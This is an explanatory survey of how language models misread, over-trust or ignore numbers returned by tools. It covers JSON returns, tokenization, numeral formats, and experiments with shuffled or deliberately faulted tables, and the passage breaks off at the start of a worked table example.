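# How Language Models Go Wrong with the Numbers Their Tools Return

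## How a number gets from a tool into a decision

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as databases, calculators, sensors, programs that run code, and APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data from another), in whatever order the task seems to need. Agents look up balances, compare prices and place orders, often using numbers they did not produce. A tool sends these numbers back as text, called the tool return, and the model has to interpret that text correctly before it reports a figure or acts on one.

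Several steps lie between the return and the decision, and each can go wrong in its own way. Take an invented case. A user asks an agent what her holding of a digital coin is worth in dollars, and tells it to sell half if the price is rising. The agent queries a wallet service and gets this back:

`{"balance": "2500000", "decimals": 6, "prices": [1.9, 2.0, 2.1]}`

According to the service's documentation, "decimals" is the power of ten to divide the balance by, and the dollar prices are listed from newest to oldest. So the user holds 2.5 units, the latest price is $1.90, and the holding is worth $4.75. The price has been falling, and the agent should sell nothing.

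### The call and the return

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes tool use in five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request along with a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The application runs the tool, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. The model can make an error before any number comes back. If it puts the wrong wallet address in the call, the tool returns the correct balance of someone else's wallet.

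Developers can return a tool's output in any format, and OpenAI says the model "will interpret that string as needed". They often choose JSON, a text format for data. Bray's *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* defines its building blocks: strings, numbers, true/false values, an empty value, objects (unordered collections of name/value pairs) and arrays (ordered lists).

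The balance in the example is in quotation marks, which formally makes it text. Many programs cannot hold whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,991 exactly, so a stricter version of JSON, which The RFC Archive reproduces, recommends sending such numbers as strings, provided the receiving program can interpret them correctly. In ordinary software, a programmer has written the conversion beforehand. In an agent, the model often has to work it out from field names and any documentation the developer supplied. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, even a tool that returns structured data should also send it as JSON text. Numbers written out like this for a model to read are called verbalized data.

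### Why the model does not store a quantity

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of values learned in training. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that tokenizers are designed to compress text. Their design doesn't take place value into account, so model families differ in how they split numbers. Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

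A tokenizer may split the balance, 2500000, into groups of three from the left (250, 000, 0) or into single digits (2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Neither version contains the quantity two and a half million in the way a spreadsheet cell does. The token 250 also begins 250000 and 25000000, so its value depends on how many digits come after it. The model has to reconstruct the size of the number from the pieces, and it typically errs by dropping or adding a zero.

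*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recover properties of the numbers 0 to 999 from their token vectors in older or small models. With Llama-3.2-1B, the classifier recovered the last digit almost perfectly, scoring 99.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is full agreement, but it could not recover the remainder after division by 7 at all. This suggests that the way we write numbers shapes what a model learns about them, though the vectors may also encode magnitude.

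### The same sums in other scripts and formats

If written form matters this much, changing it should hurt calculation even when the quantities stay the same. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (January 2026) tested this in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. They rewrote 336 addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, with operands of one to eight digits, in 20 other numeral scripts, including Devanagari and Thai. They also tested the familiar digits with separators from six regional formats. Of the nine models tested, the five small ones mostly failed to read the other scripts, so the main results on scripts come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

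These four models could generally read the numerals. Asked to convert them to the digits 0–9, Claude got 92% right, GPT-4o and Gemini 89%, and Llama 77%. But their accuracy on the arithmetic fell by roughly 66 to 87% on average, so a model can evidently recognise a number and still fail to calculate with it. Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. A prompt with a table matching each digit to its familiar equivalent helped more than any other.

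The results on separators are closer to the numbers an agent handles at work. Some models handled 922,436.38 as well as plain digits, or better. The style used in much of continental Europe, 922.436,38, gave the worst results. After adjustment for the operation, the number of digits and the prompt, switching to the European style cut the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth, and Indian grouping (9,22,436.38) cut them to about a quarter. Reddy and colleagues found that a substantial share of the digit groups separated by full stops in training data come from text such as internet addresses, not sums. They think this confuses models during calculations, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%, while describing the separators helped very little.

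Gemini did badly with all six formats, and it is the only one of the four models that splits numbers into single digits. The researchers think the splitting contributed to its poor results. Their results for small models cast some doubt on this, because Qwen3 4B also splits every digit and its best scores matched those of the large models.

The models had to give only an answer to each prompt, without intermediate reasoning or tools, and they are well behind the best models of December 2026. An agent today would probably use a code executor to calculate the sum. It would still have to put the right number into the code, and a program that expects English notation will read "922.436" as a little over nine hundred.

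### Field, scale and order

Finding the balance is easy in a return with three fields, but real returns are longer. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, collected returns from six services that averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters. In that much text, a model can take the value from a neighbouring record or a similarly named field.

Tools also differ in where they put the unit. In OpenAI's weather example, the temperature is the string "25" and a separate field holds the "C". Kate and colleagues found a price field whose values were text starting with "USD". The scale can be in a separate field too. In the standard for digital coins on Ethereum, a blockchain, a "decimals" value of 8 means that the reader should divide the raw amount by 100,000,000. In the invented example, an agent that skips this division reports $4.75 million. Scale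 may also have been a factor when Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent, made a transfer that was far too large.

An agent can also misread the order of prices in time. A JSON array preserves the order of its items, but the format doesn't indicate which end is the latest. If the agent reads the list backwards, the current price appears to be $2.10 and rising, so it reports $5.25 and sells half the holding. Price lists caused this kind of mistake in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between language models. This error is harder to catch than the other because hardly anyone would question $5.25, whereas most people would notice something wrong with $4.75 million.

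A developer can reduce the guesswork with an output schema, a machine-readable description of what the tool returns. The Model Context Protocol supports these schemas, but they clarify units and the order of values only if the developer includes that information.

### Weighing, calculating and acting

Even if the model has read everything correctly, it still has to decide how much to trust the number the tool returned. Its prior is the answer it would have given before seeing that number, along with how confident it would have been. The model has almost no prior for a stranger's wallet balance, but it may have a strong prior that is two years out of date for the price of a famous coin.

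Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. The model can accept the result, reject it or recompute. Checking the last digit would catch an error like 138 but not 137, which ends in the same digit as the correct result. If the model was already inclined to make the mistake of answering 137, the calculator's output reinforces it.

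The order in which a model sees information can matter too. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (August 2026) tested Qwen3 and Gemma models with measurements that pointed to the right answer and a tool's forecast that did not. The models often scored close to zero when the measurements came first, but accuracy improved substantially when the measurements came after the forecast.

The next step is to calculate 2.5 × 1.9. If the model does this without a calculator, tokens matter again, because they determine how much of the answer it must produce at once. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, September 2026) reports on small models trained from scratch on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. A model that has 578 as a single token must produce all three digits at once, while a model with one token per digit can work them out in turn. The digit-by-digit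 models learned reliably, and their best versions scored 100%, against 85.3% for the best whole-number models. The researchers wrote every number backwards in training, units first, which makes carrying easy, so the gap may be different in ordinary use.

Finally, the agent reports the number or acts on it, and acting can require reversing the conversion. If the tool that sells coins expects raw amounts, an agent selling half the holding has to send "1250000". Sending 1.25 would be an error, even if the agent worked out that figure correctly.

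### Four failures

Misreading is when the model takes the wrong value, unit, scale, order or field from a correct return. The unread decimals and the reversed prices are both examples.

Over-reliance can occur only when a tool returns a wrong value. For example, a fault might add three zeros to the balance. An hour ago, the same call returned "2500000", or 2.5 units, and the user has bought nothing since. The model could have used that history to reject the new figure, but it reports 2,500 units.

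Ignored data is a correct return that the model doesn't use. The model might value the coin at $1.00 because that was the price in its training data, or accept the user's claim that the price is "around three dollars". *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, May 2026) reports something close to the second case. When motion-sensor readings contradicted what a user claimed to be doing, four models of 4 to 35 billion parameters accepted the user's claim in 88.8 to 100% of cases.

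Anchoring affects estimates. For example, a user mentions that a friend once paid $4.00 for the coin, then asks for a forecast, and the model gives a higher one than that old price justifies as evidence. The four categories don't include arithmetic mistakes or tool calls with the wrong inputs.

A model over-relies on a tool's result when it gives the result too much weight relative to its other information, and ignores data when it gives the result too little. If a remedy only lowers that weight, the model will accept fewer wrong results but also reject more correct ones. To reduce both errors, a remedy has to help the model tell correct results from wrong ones.

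In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (September 2026), Yang, Song and colleagues altered tool returns so that they were wrong and measured the adoption rate, the share of these runs in which the model gave the wrong content as its answer. They tested six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini) and three from other developers (Muse-Glimmer-30B, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-30B). They then added an instruction to compare returns with prior knowledge. For web search, the instruction lowered mean adoption from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct returns from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every avoided adoption had become a right answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only where about 30% or more of search returns are wrong.

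With a code executor, the same instruction cut adoption from 40.2% to 31.2% and had no downside, probably because the models could do most of the sums themselves. Checking a returned number against their own calculation is a much better test than checking a returned fact against an outdated memory.

Training a model to resist misleading information can make it much worse at using correct information. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (August 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on pairs of answers to prefer the one that resisted a misleading hint. Accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.3%, but accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, well below the retrained model's 70.9% with no hint. Qwen3-4B lost less than three points with correct hints. When the training also included correct hints, irrelevant hints and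 no hint, Llama reached 63.1% with misleading hints and 80.0% with correct ones. The loss is therefore avoidable, but a test that contains only wrong returns would not detect it.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these failures in five main ways.

| Method | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading tests | Ask questions with known answers about correct returns, as Kate and colleagues did | How often a model misreads, and which questions it finds hard | How it treats a return that is wrong |
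| Controlled changes to the data | Alter one thing, such as the number format or the value itself, and compare the answers | That the change caused the difference | How often such returns occur in practice |
| Formal models | Fit an equation for how a return shifts the model's answers, as Kawada and Kellis did | How much of an answer comes from the prior and how much from the return | Whether the equation holds on other tasks |
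| Audits of traces | Read the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Where a wrong number seems to enter, and whether the model noted a conflict | What drove the answer; some companies release only summaries of traces |
| Live systems | Reconstruct what an agent did with real money or real users | That a failure happens outside the laboratory, and what it cost | The cause, often, and how common the failure is |

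Comparisons of numerical reasoning between model families need extra care, because some of the gap between, say, a Llama and a Qwen model may come from how their tokenizers split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only about 10% reported how the models they tested split numbers into tokens, while 69% compared models with different schemes without mentioning the difference.

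## Tests of reading values from API returns

Kate and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, measured misreading directly in October 2025 with a reading test that used real JSON from six commercial services. The data covered hotels, hotel rooms, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The researchers wrote 50 question templates, each with a short program that computes the right answer, and filled them in to get 1,298 questions.

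The questions fall into three types. The 580 lookup questions ask for one value, such as how many rooms of a particular kind are available. The 394 filtering questions ask for every record that meets a condition, such as all the hotels with free parking. The 324 aggregation questions require the model to combine several records, for instance by counting them.

Kate and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier. Thirteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other two were GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model received the API return and the question, with no worked examples, and could write at most 1,000 tokens. The main score was exact match, under which a correct answer could differ from the reference in capitalization, spacing, rounding or list order, but could not have extra words around it.

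### Longer returns

To isolate the effect of length, the researchers merged records into returns of 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. Over that range, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Real returns can be even longer, and the longest filing return they collected had almost five million characters. They excluded about a fifth of the returns they collected because those would not have fitted into 65,000 tokens. Oversized returns also cause problems before a model reads them. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 18 reported problems with handling tool responses, seven of which concern size.

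In the 80,000-token returns, the models also generally did better when the record with the answer came later. Kate and colleagues moved that record from first place to eighth, and accuracy varied by 5% for GPT-4o and by 75% for Mistral Large. The prompt put the question after the data, so later records were also closer to the question, and the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of distance. Experiments that shuffle the rows of a table test order more directly. Either way, the pattern is a problem for agents that use services which list the newest or best match first.

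The researchers also read through 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A common mistake was to take the right field from the wrong record, for example the floor area of a different room type. Other mistakes came from similar field names, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", which the hotel-room service returns with different contents. In one case the model had to say where flight 1406 lands. The API returned a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change in Helsinki, and flight 1406 was only the first leg. The model gave the code for Stockholm, where the whole journey ended, instead of the code for Helsinki.

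The researchers then gave some of the models only the parts of the return needed for the answer. This version averaged about 5,000 characters, compared with 61,000 for the full return, and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. These gains are an upper bound, because the researchers used the answer program to decide what to keep, and a working agent has no such program. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the material around the value.

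Changing the notation is an easier way to shorten a return, but it seems to work less well. Kutschka and Geiger (May 2026), in *Notation Matters*, replaced JSON with two compact formats, TOON and TRON, which drop much of the repeated punctuation and field names. They tested Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 4 Scout and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. With TRON in the tool descriptions and returns, average accuracy over four benchmarks ranged from 3 points better than JSON, for Mistral, to 14 points worse, for Qwen without reasoning. TRON saved at most 27% of the tokens. These scores cover choosing a tool and filling in its inputs as well as reading what comes back, so they are only indirect evidence about misreading. Familiarity may partly explain the drops in accuracy, since models have seen far more JSON in training than TOON or TRON.

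### Answering directly or writing code

An agent can get a value out of a return by reading the text and answering, or by writing and running a short program that searches the data. Kate and colleagues compared the two approaches with every model. The table gives exact-match accuracy, in per cent, for four of the models when the prompt also included a schema for the return.

| Model | Lookup, direct | Lookup, code | Filtering, direct | Filtering, code | Aggregation, direct | Aggregation, code |
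|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.7 | 78.8 | 44.7 | 64.2 | 56.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 79.7 | 41.9 | 60.7 | 45.1 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 74.6 | 50.6 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.6 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 55.9 | 96.6 |

With a schema, code beat direct answers on filtering and aggregation for all 15 models. Without one, two weaker models were exceptions. Mixtral 8x22B did better answering directly on both types, and Granite 3.3 8B did so on aggregation. On lookup, direct answers beat code for 10 of the 15 models without a schema and for 8 with one.

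Code most likely does better because a program applies the same comparison to every record, so the model only has to describe the procedure correctly once. One question, for example, asked for all available rooms with a gross rate below 112.89 dollars. To answer it directly, a model has to find every rate in a long text, compare each with the limit, and keep track of the rooms that qualify, and a single slip makes the list wrong.

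In a lookup question, the value is already in the text, so the model only has to find and copy it. Writing a program adds ways to fail, because the model must get the nesting of the data and the type of each value right. When GPT-4o switched from direct answers to code, 14% of all lookup questions went from right to wrong, and only 1% went from wrong to right. On aggregation questions, 2% went from right to wrong and 40% from wrong to right.

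Some of the direct scores probably understate how well the models read. GPT-OSS-120B got none of the 394 filtering questions right, which seems to be due more to the form of its replies than to its reading. Exact match penalises any text around the answer, and models trained to reason tend to write a lot of it. On about 500 questions with answers averaging six characters, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 wrote replies averaging 1,044 characters. The 1,000-token limit may also have cut some replies short.

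In another comparison, Kate and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step and counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. Direct answers then beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models, up from 5 without the reasoning. The lenient scoring favours wordy replies, but the shift suggests that models that reason step by step depend less on code than the table implies. An agent that passes a bare value to its next tool would still benefit from code's tidier output.

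Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, built the code approach into a component that developers can place between a tool and an agent. They report an average improvement of 16% over direct prompting. They credit this figure to the earlier work, and it comes from the same set of questions and the same number of models, so it isn't an independent result.

### What a schema leaves out

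Adding a schema raised the accuracy of code for 14 of the 15 models, by up to 12.6 points, and barely changed it for the other. It helped much less with direct answers, where it lowered the scores of more than half the models. This makes sense, since a programmer needs to know the fields' names, types and nesting in advance, while a reader can see them in the data.

But a schema describes the structure of the data and may not show how the values are formatted. For the prices that began with "USD", the schema gave only the type, string, and not the currency code. A program will crash if it tries to convert such a string directly to a number. If it compares the prices as text instead, it will run but rank "USD 95.00" above "USD 112.89", because it compares character by character and 9 comes after 1. A model that reads the return directly has the currency code in its input and is unlikely to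 make either mistake.

One remedy is to show the model the data as well as the schema. Code was most accurate when the prompt contained the full return. When the full return didn't fit, a shortened version with one example from each list worked better than the schema alone.

The prompt may have lowered the code approach's score, because it told models to remove non-numeric characters from numeric strings before converting them to integers. Applied literally, that instruction turns "USD 112.89" into 11289, because it removes the decimal point. Such errors are hard to notice because the code still runs. The programs GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote almost always ran, so nearly all their wrong answers were incorrect results rather than crashes. Coding agents that analyse time series face the same risk.

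### Results from newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best models of December 2026 misread JSON. The closest newer tests use long texts other than JSON, and their results suggest that models have become much better at finding one item but still struggle to collect many.

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) describes RULER, a standard set of long-text tasks, as largely saturated, meaning that frontier models' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. OOLONG is not largely saturated. Its tasks, in which a model classifies many items in a long document and answers questions about the totals, resemble the aggregation questions about JSON.

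In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (July 2026), Jain and Velingker separated the two tasks. They gave models lists of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and asked for either any or all of the runs of consecutive strings that met certain conditions. Every list contained exactly one such run, so the correct answer was the same in both versions. Most of the models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models, did considerably worse when asked for all. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and did much better, which the difficulty of searching the whole list doesn't explain.

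Longer text also still lowers accuracy, at least for the eleven models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026). When they answered questions about collections of documents, their accuracy fell by 23.9 points on average as the text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and it fell fastest on aggregation questions. The decline can be abrupt. GLM 4.7 had lost only 3 points at 128,000 tokens but 29 at 200,000. A developer who tests an agent on medium-sized returns could easily miss such a drop.

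Some failures on long inputs happen because the model reaches its output limit before answering, not because it misreads the input. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (September 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on counting records scattered through long texts. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, the model was right in 22 of 30 attempts without reasoning and in only 14 of 30 with it. Twelve of the reasoning attempts used up their limit of 4,096 tokens, most of them while repeating phrases. The model may well have been able to find the record in those attempts, but it never gave an answer. A short output limit could have had similar effects on the JSON test.

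### One reading error in 1,287 steps

Evidence from phone-operating agents appears to support the opposite conclusion. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gave 19 agents 557 tasks, such as ordering food or comparing products, in simulated versions of 17 popular apps. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of them. To find out whether agents failed because they misread numbers, the researchers examined the tasks involving numbers in JD, a Chinese shopping app. They chose JD because it had the densest numerical content, with prices, discounts, quantities and ratings.

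Claude Opus 4.7 failed 17 of the 27 tasks, GPT-5 failed 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25. Feng and colleagues checked every screenshot from these failed attempts by hand, comparing what the agent had read with what the screen showed. They didn't use a model for this because, they argue, a model that misreads numbers can't reliably catch another model doing the same. Across 1,287 steps in these attempts, they found one reading error, by Gemini. They attribute almost all the failures to errors in reasoning.

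The rate looks smaller than it is because many of the steps counted in a phone task are taps and swipes, which don't require the agent to read a number. Of the 62 failed attempts, one (1.6%) had a reading error. That is still low, and stronger models don't obviously explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 17% of the full benchmark.

A likelier explanation is that a phone screen is much easier to read than a JSON return. The screen shows a few items, and a designer has put the label next to each number, placed the decimal point and added the currency sign. A JSON return can contain hundreds of records, with the unit in a different field or missing. An agent using a phone reads a long list one screen at a time, so it rarely has to pick a value out of tens of thousands of characters.

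The two groups also counted errors differently. In one Amazon task outside the audit, the agent had to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. None of the 19 agents got the correct total of 3,118.98. Every total they reported was too low, apparently because they stopped before the end of the list. Feng and colleagues class this as incomplete information gathering, and the agents may have read each price they reached accurately. If the cart had been returned as JSON, the return would have contained every item, and a model that overlooked one would have got the question wrong.

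On this reading, the results are compatible. Strong models rarely misread a clearly labeled number in front of them, but they have more trouble finding all the numbers that matter and applying a condition to them. The phone tasks suggest the same weakness, since Claude Opus 4.7 completed 25 of 45 tasks that involved arithmetic but 9 of 21 that required it to filter by a threshold. The audit covers only one app and three agents, and Feng and colleagues say that the near-zero rate needs confirming elsewhere.

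### Numbers as text and as charts

Charts might help models that struggle with long columns of numbers. *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues, November 2025) tested this in a virtual stock market where agents traded against each other and their bids set the prices. It reports that agents given plain text focused on individual and recent values and missed the overall trend, and that charts improved both their reasoning and their trading.

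The first version of the work, *LLM Knows Geometry Better than Algebra* (February 2025), gives figures for two models that could read images. GPT-4o earned a total return of 13.0% with text, 17.1% with charts and 26.2% with both. Gemini 1.5 earned 14.3%, 19.0% and 24.0%. In a two-month simulation with real NASDAQ share prices, GPT-4o made 8.7% with text, 9.9% with charts and 12.2% with both. In all three comparisons, returns were lowest with text alone and highest with both, plausibly because a chart shows a trend more readily while text supplies the exact prices.

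Profit is a poor measure of reading, though, because it depends on strategy, luck and what the other traders do. Only one agent in the virtual market received charts alone, and only one received both text and charts. Differences between models were as large as the effect of the charts. Qwen 2.5, with text only, earned 30.4%, more than either GPT-4o or Gemini earned with both. The charts also arranged trades and prices over time, which saved the agents from doing so. A text summary of daily highs, lows and percentage changes might have helped as much, but this wasn't tested. All these models are much less capable than today's.

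### A correct return and a clear question

The returns in the JSON test are always correct, so a model that copies whatever it finds can get full marks on the lookup questions. That model would also repeat a wrong balance. High accuracy on the test therefore doesn't show whether a model relies too much on what its tools return.

The questions are also unusually clear. The templates name the field or state the condition, and a program can compute the answer, although Kate and colleagues found a few questions that were ambiguous or convoluted. A real user is more likely to ask for a cheap room near the station. The agent then has to decide whether "cheap" refers to the rate before or after tax, per night or for the whole stay, and the return may have a field for each. If it chooses the wrong field, it could read the number correctly and still book the wrong room.

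## Experiments that rearrange or damage a table

Suppose a table lists ten hotels with their nightly rates, and a model has to name the cheapest. Shuffling the rows changes neither the data nor the right answer. If the model is right with one order and wrong with another, the difference must come from how it read the table. Researchers compare results on the same table in different orders, so they don't have to allow for some tables being harder than others.

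The test works only if the order carries no information. That rules out price lists in time order, which some agents in Alpha Arena misread, and questions about the last row. A model may answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, so one changed answer proves little, and researchers have to compare averages over many tables.

Researchers can also damage some of the cells and test whether the model still answers correctly, provided the rest of the table is enough to determine the right answer. These experiments test over-reliance as well as misreading, because the returned table contains both an error and the evidence against it.

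### Shuffled rows and columns

Dong, Chen and colleagues (May 2026), in *The Power of Order*, shuffled small tables from three standard question sets, WikiTQ, TATQA and FeTaQA. The tables averaged 10 to 12 rows and four or five columns. The researchers kept the header on top and removed questions that depended on order, at most 3% of any set. Gemini 2.5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer, without access to the table.

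| Model and questions | Original | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Random order | Worst of 20 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WikiTQ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, TATQA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5, WikiTQ | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5, TATQA | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
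| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TATQA | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Moving columns did more harm than moving rows. Dong and colleagues suggest this is because the model receives a table as text, one row after another. Shuffling the rows leaves the text of each row intact, while moving a column changes every row.

For open-weight models, the researchers also built an automatic search that uses the model's internal calculations to look for the table order that makes the right answer least likely. Llama's score on TATQA fell to 0.20, and Qwen2.5-14B's score on WikiTQ fell from 0.47 to 0.26, compared with 0.33 for a random order. In one example, Llama had to say which Australian sports competition had the largest average match attendance. With the original table, it correctly named the State of Origin series, at 62,202. With the harmful order, it copied out the table, changed 62,202 to 62.202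 and the year 2011 to 2.011, and never gave the right answer.

A worst case shows how much someone could mislead an agent by arranging its data. The random order is a better guide to how an agent handles the results that tools ordinarily return. The "worst of 20" scores also partly reflect chance, since the lowest of 20 attempts will be low whenever a model's answers vary for any reason.

Even the losses from a random order are surprisingly large for such small tables, but they call for caution because the starting scores look too high. GPT-4o got 0.95 on WikiTQ, while the much newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 78.6% on the full WikiTQ test set in *Beyond Linearization* (2026). Shuffling may also have removed information from some tables, though this probably isn't the main explanation for the losses. Financial reports, the source of TATQA, often group rows under subheadings, and shuffling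 separates rows from their subheadings. But reversing the rows would also put subheadings in the wrong place, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.01.

*RoTA* (2026) reports smaller losses, of about 4 to 8 points, for two systems that give a language model a separate representation of the table's structure along with the text. The losses may be smaller because the test shuffled only the text. Answers also changed more often than the drop in accuracy suggests. When both rows and columns were shuffled, the better system's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 57.3%, but it repeated its original answer in only 55% of cases. Many of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, or from wrong to right.

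### Five kinds of fault

The main test of damaged tables comes from Gu, Zhang and colleagues (June 2025), in *RADAR*. They and a group of data scientists collected 53 questions about real tables, on subjects such as taxi rides, nurses' pay and exam results. They made sure that each table was clean, then wrote programs that put in one of five kinds of fault:

- missing data, such as a blank where a ride's distance should be;
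- bad values, meaning obvious errors or placeholders such as -1, 9999 or a drop-off time of 99:99;
- outliers, such as a fare of $10,000 for a short ride;
- inconsistent formatting, such as "22 lbs" in one row and "22 pounds" in another;
- inconsistent logic, where cells contradict each other, such as a ride that ends before it starts.

The damage affects at most a tenth of the rows, but these rows always matter to the answer, so a model that runs the obvious calculation on the damaged table gets a wrong result or an error message. The researchers set the right answer by repairing each table and calculating from the repaired version. They filled in a lost value if other cells determined it and otherwise removed the row. They varied the faults and the size of the tables to produce 2,980 test items.

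With code, o4-mini answered all 53 questions correctly on clean tables of about 8,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 83.3% with outliers, 79.2% with inconsistent formatting, 54.7% with bad values, 50.9% with missing data and 41.1% with inconsistent logic. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 98.1% on clean tables to 30.4% with inconsistent logic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 84.9% to 44.6%. Accuracy fell even though the prompt had told every model to look out for all five kinds of fault.

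Contradictions are probably hardest because each cell looks fine on its own. A fare of $10,000 stands out in its column, but a drop-off time of 14:10 looks wrong only next to a pick-up time of 14:30, so the model has to compare the two to find the error.

Using code seems to lead models into a different mistake. Gu and colleagues saw models apply stock routines, such as deleting every row with a blank, without working out what was wrong. Deletion is right for some rows, but in others it throws away data that could be recovered. With code, o4-mini was right on 67.6% of the items that required deleting a row, but on only 44.8% of those that required working out a value from other cells. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 66.7% and 31.4%.

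Models without code also did worse on larger tables. They went through the tables row by row, and their accuracy was close to zero by 16,000 tokens, while accuracy with code stayed fairly steady.

### Finding the faulty rows

A wrong answer on a damaged table could mean that the model missed the fault or that it noticed the fault and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) separated the two in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. Annotators marked the critical rows in 154 items from RADAR, where a critical row has at least one wrong cell that could affect the answer. A misspelled driver's name doesn't make a row critical if the question is about fares.

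In the discovery experiment, the model had to list the critical rows, those with faults that could affect the answer, instead of answering the question. The complete discovery rate is the percentage of attempts in which the list includes every critical row, so missing one row out of six counts the same as missing all six. Extra rows don't lower the score, so a model could get 100% by listing the whole table, but the models didn't do that. When they read the table directly, roughly 60 to 80% of the rows they listed were critical.

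The researchers then rearranged the rows in 60 items, 12 for each kind of fault. They moved the critical rows as a block from the front of the table to the back in five steps. For 59 of these items, which had more than one critical row, they also compared placing those rows next to each other with spreading them out around the same average position. The table gives complete discovery rates, in per cent, for models that read the items without code in August and September 2026.

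| Model | Block in first fifth | Block in second fifth | Block in last fifth | Rows together | Rows spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 52.8 | 60.6 | 54.2 | 46.3 |

All three models found the faults more often near the bottom of the table than near the top. More than half of the improvement came between the first fifth of the table and the second, so models seem especially likely to miss errors at the top.

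The JSON test left open whether closeness to the question mattered, because later records were also closer to the question. Here the prompt gave the question before the table, so closeness to the question can't explain why the model did better on later rows. Later rows are still closer to where the model starts writing, which may be the reason.

The effect of spacing was about as large. Qwen Plus found 81.8% of the critical rows on average when they were together and 77.0% when they were spread out, but its complete discovery rate fell by 16.2 points with spacing. Evidently it still found most of the faults but more often missed one or two, and a single overlooked 9999 can ruin an average. Perhaps it missed fewer when the rows were together because a run of bad values prompts a model to check the neighbouring rows.

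The spacing effect was even stronger for smaller models on another set of tables with missing values, where Qwen-Turbo fell from 80.5% to 48.0% and Qwen3-8B from 64.2% to 35.0%. The effect of position was less regular there.

Letting the models inspect the table with code weakened both effects. The gains from front to back shrank to between 3.3 and 7.2 points, and the losses from spreading the rows shrank to between 2.1 and 3.8 points. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even with code, Qwen Plus and GPT-5 Mini missed at least one critical row in about a quarter to a third of attempts. MiniMax-M2.5 did worse with code than without it, partly because it submitted its list in an invalid form in 207 of 900 attempts.

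### A marked cell and a repaired table

Finding an error is only part of the job. For example, a model might be given a table of four orders and asked for the average order total.

| Order | Units | Price per unit ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
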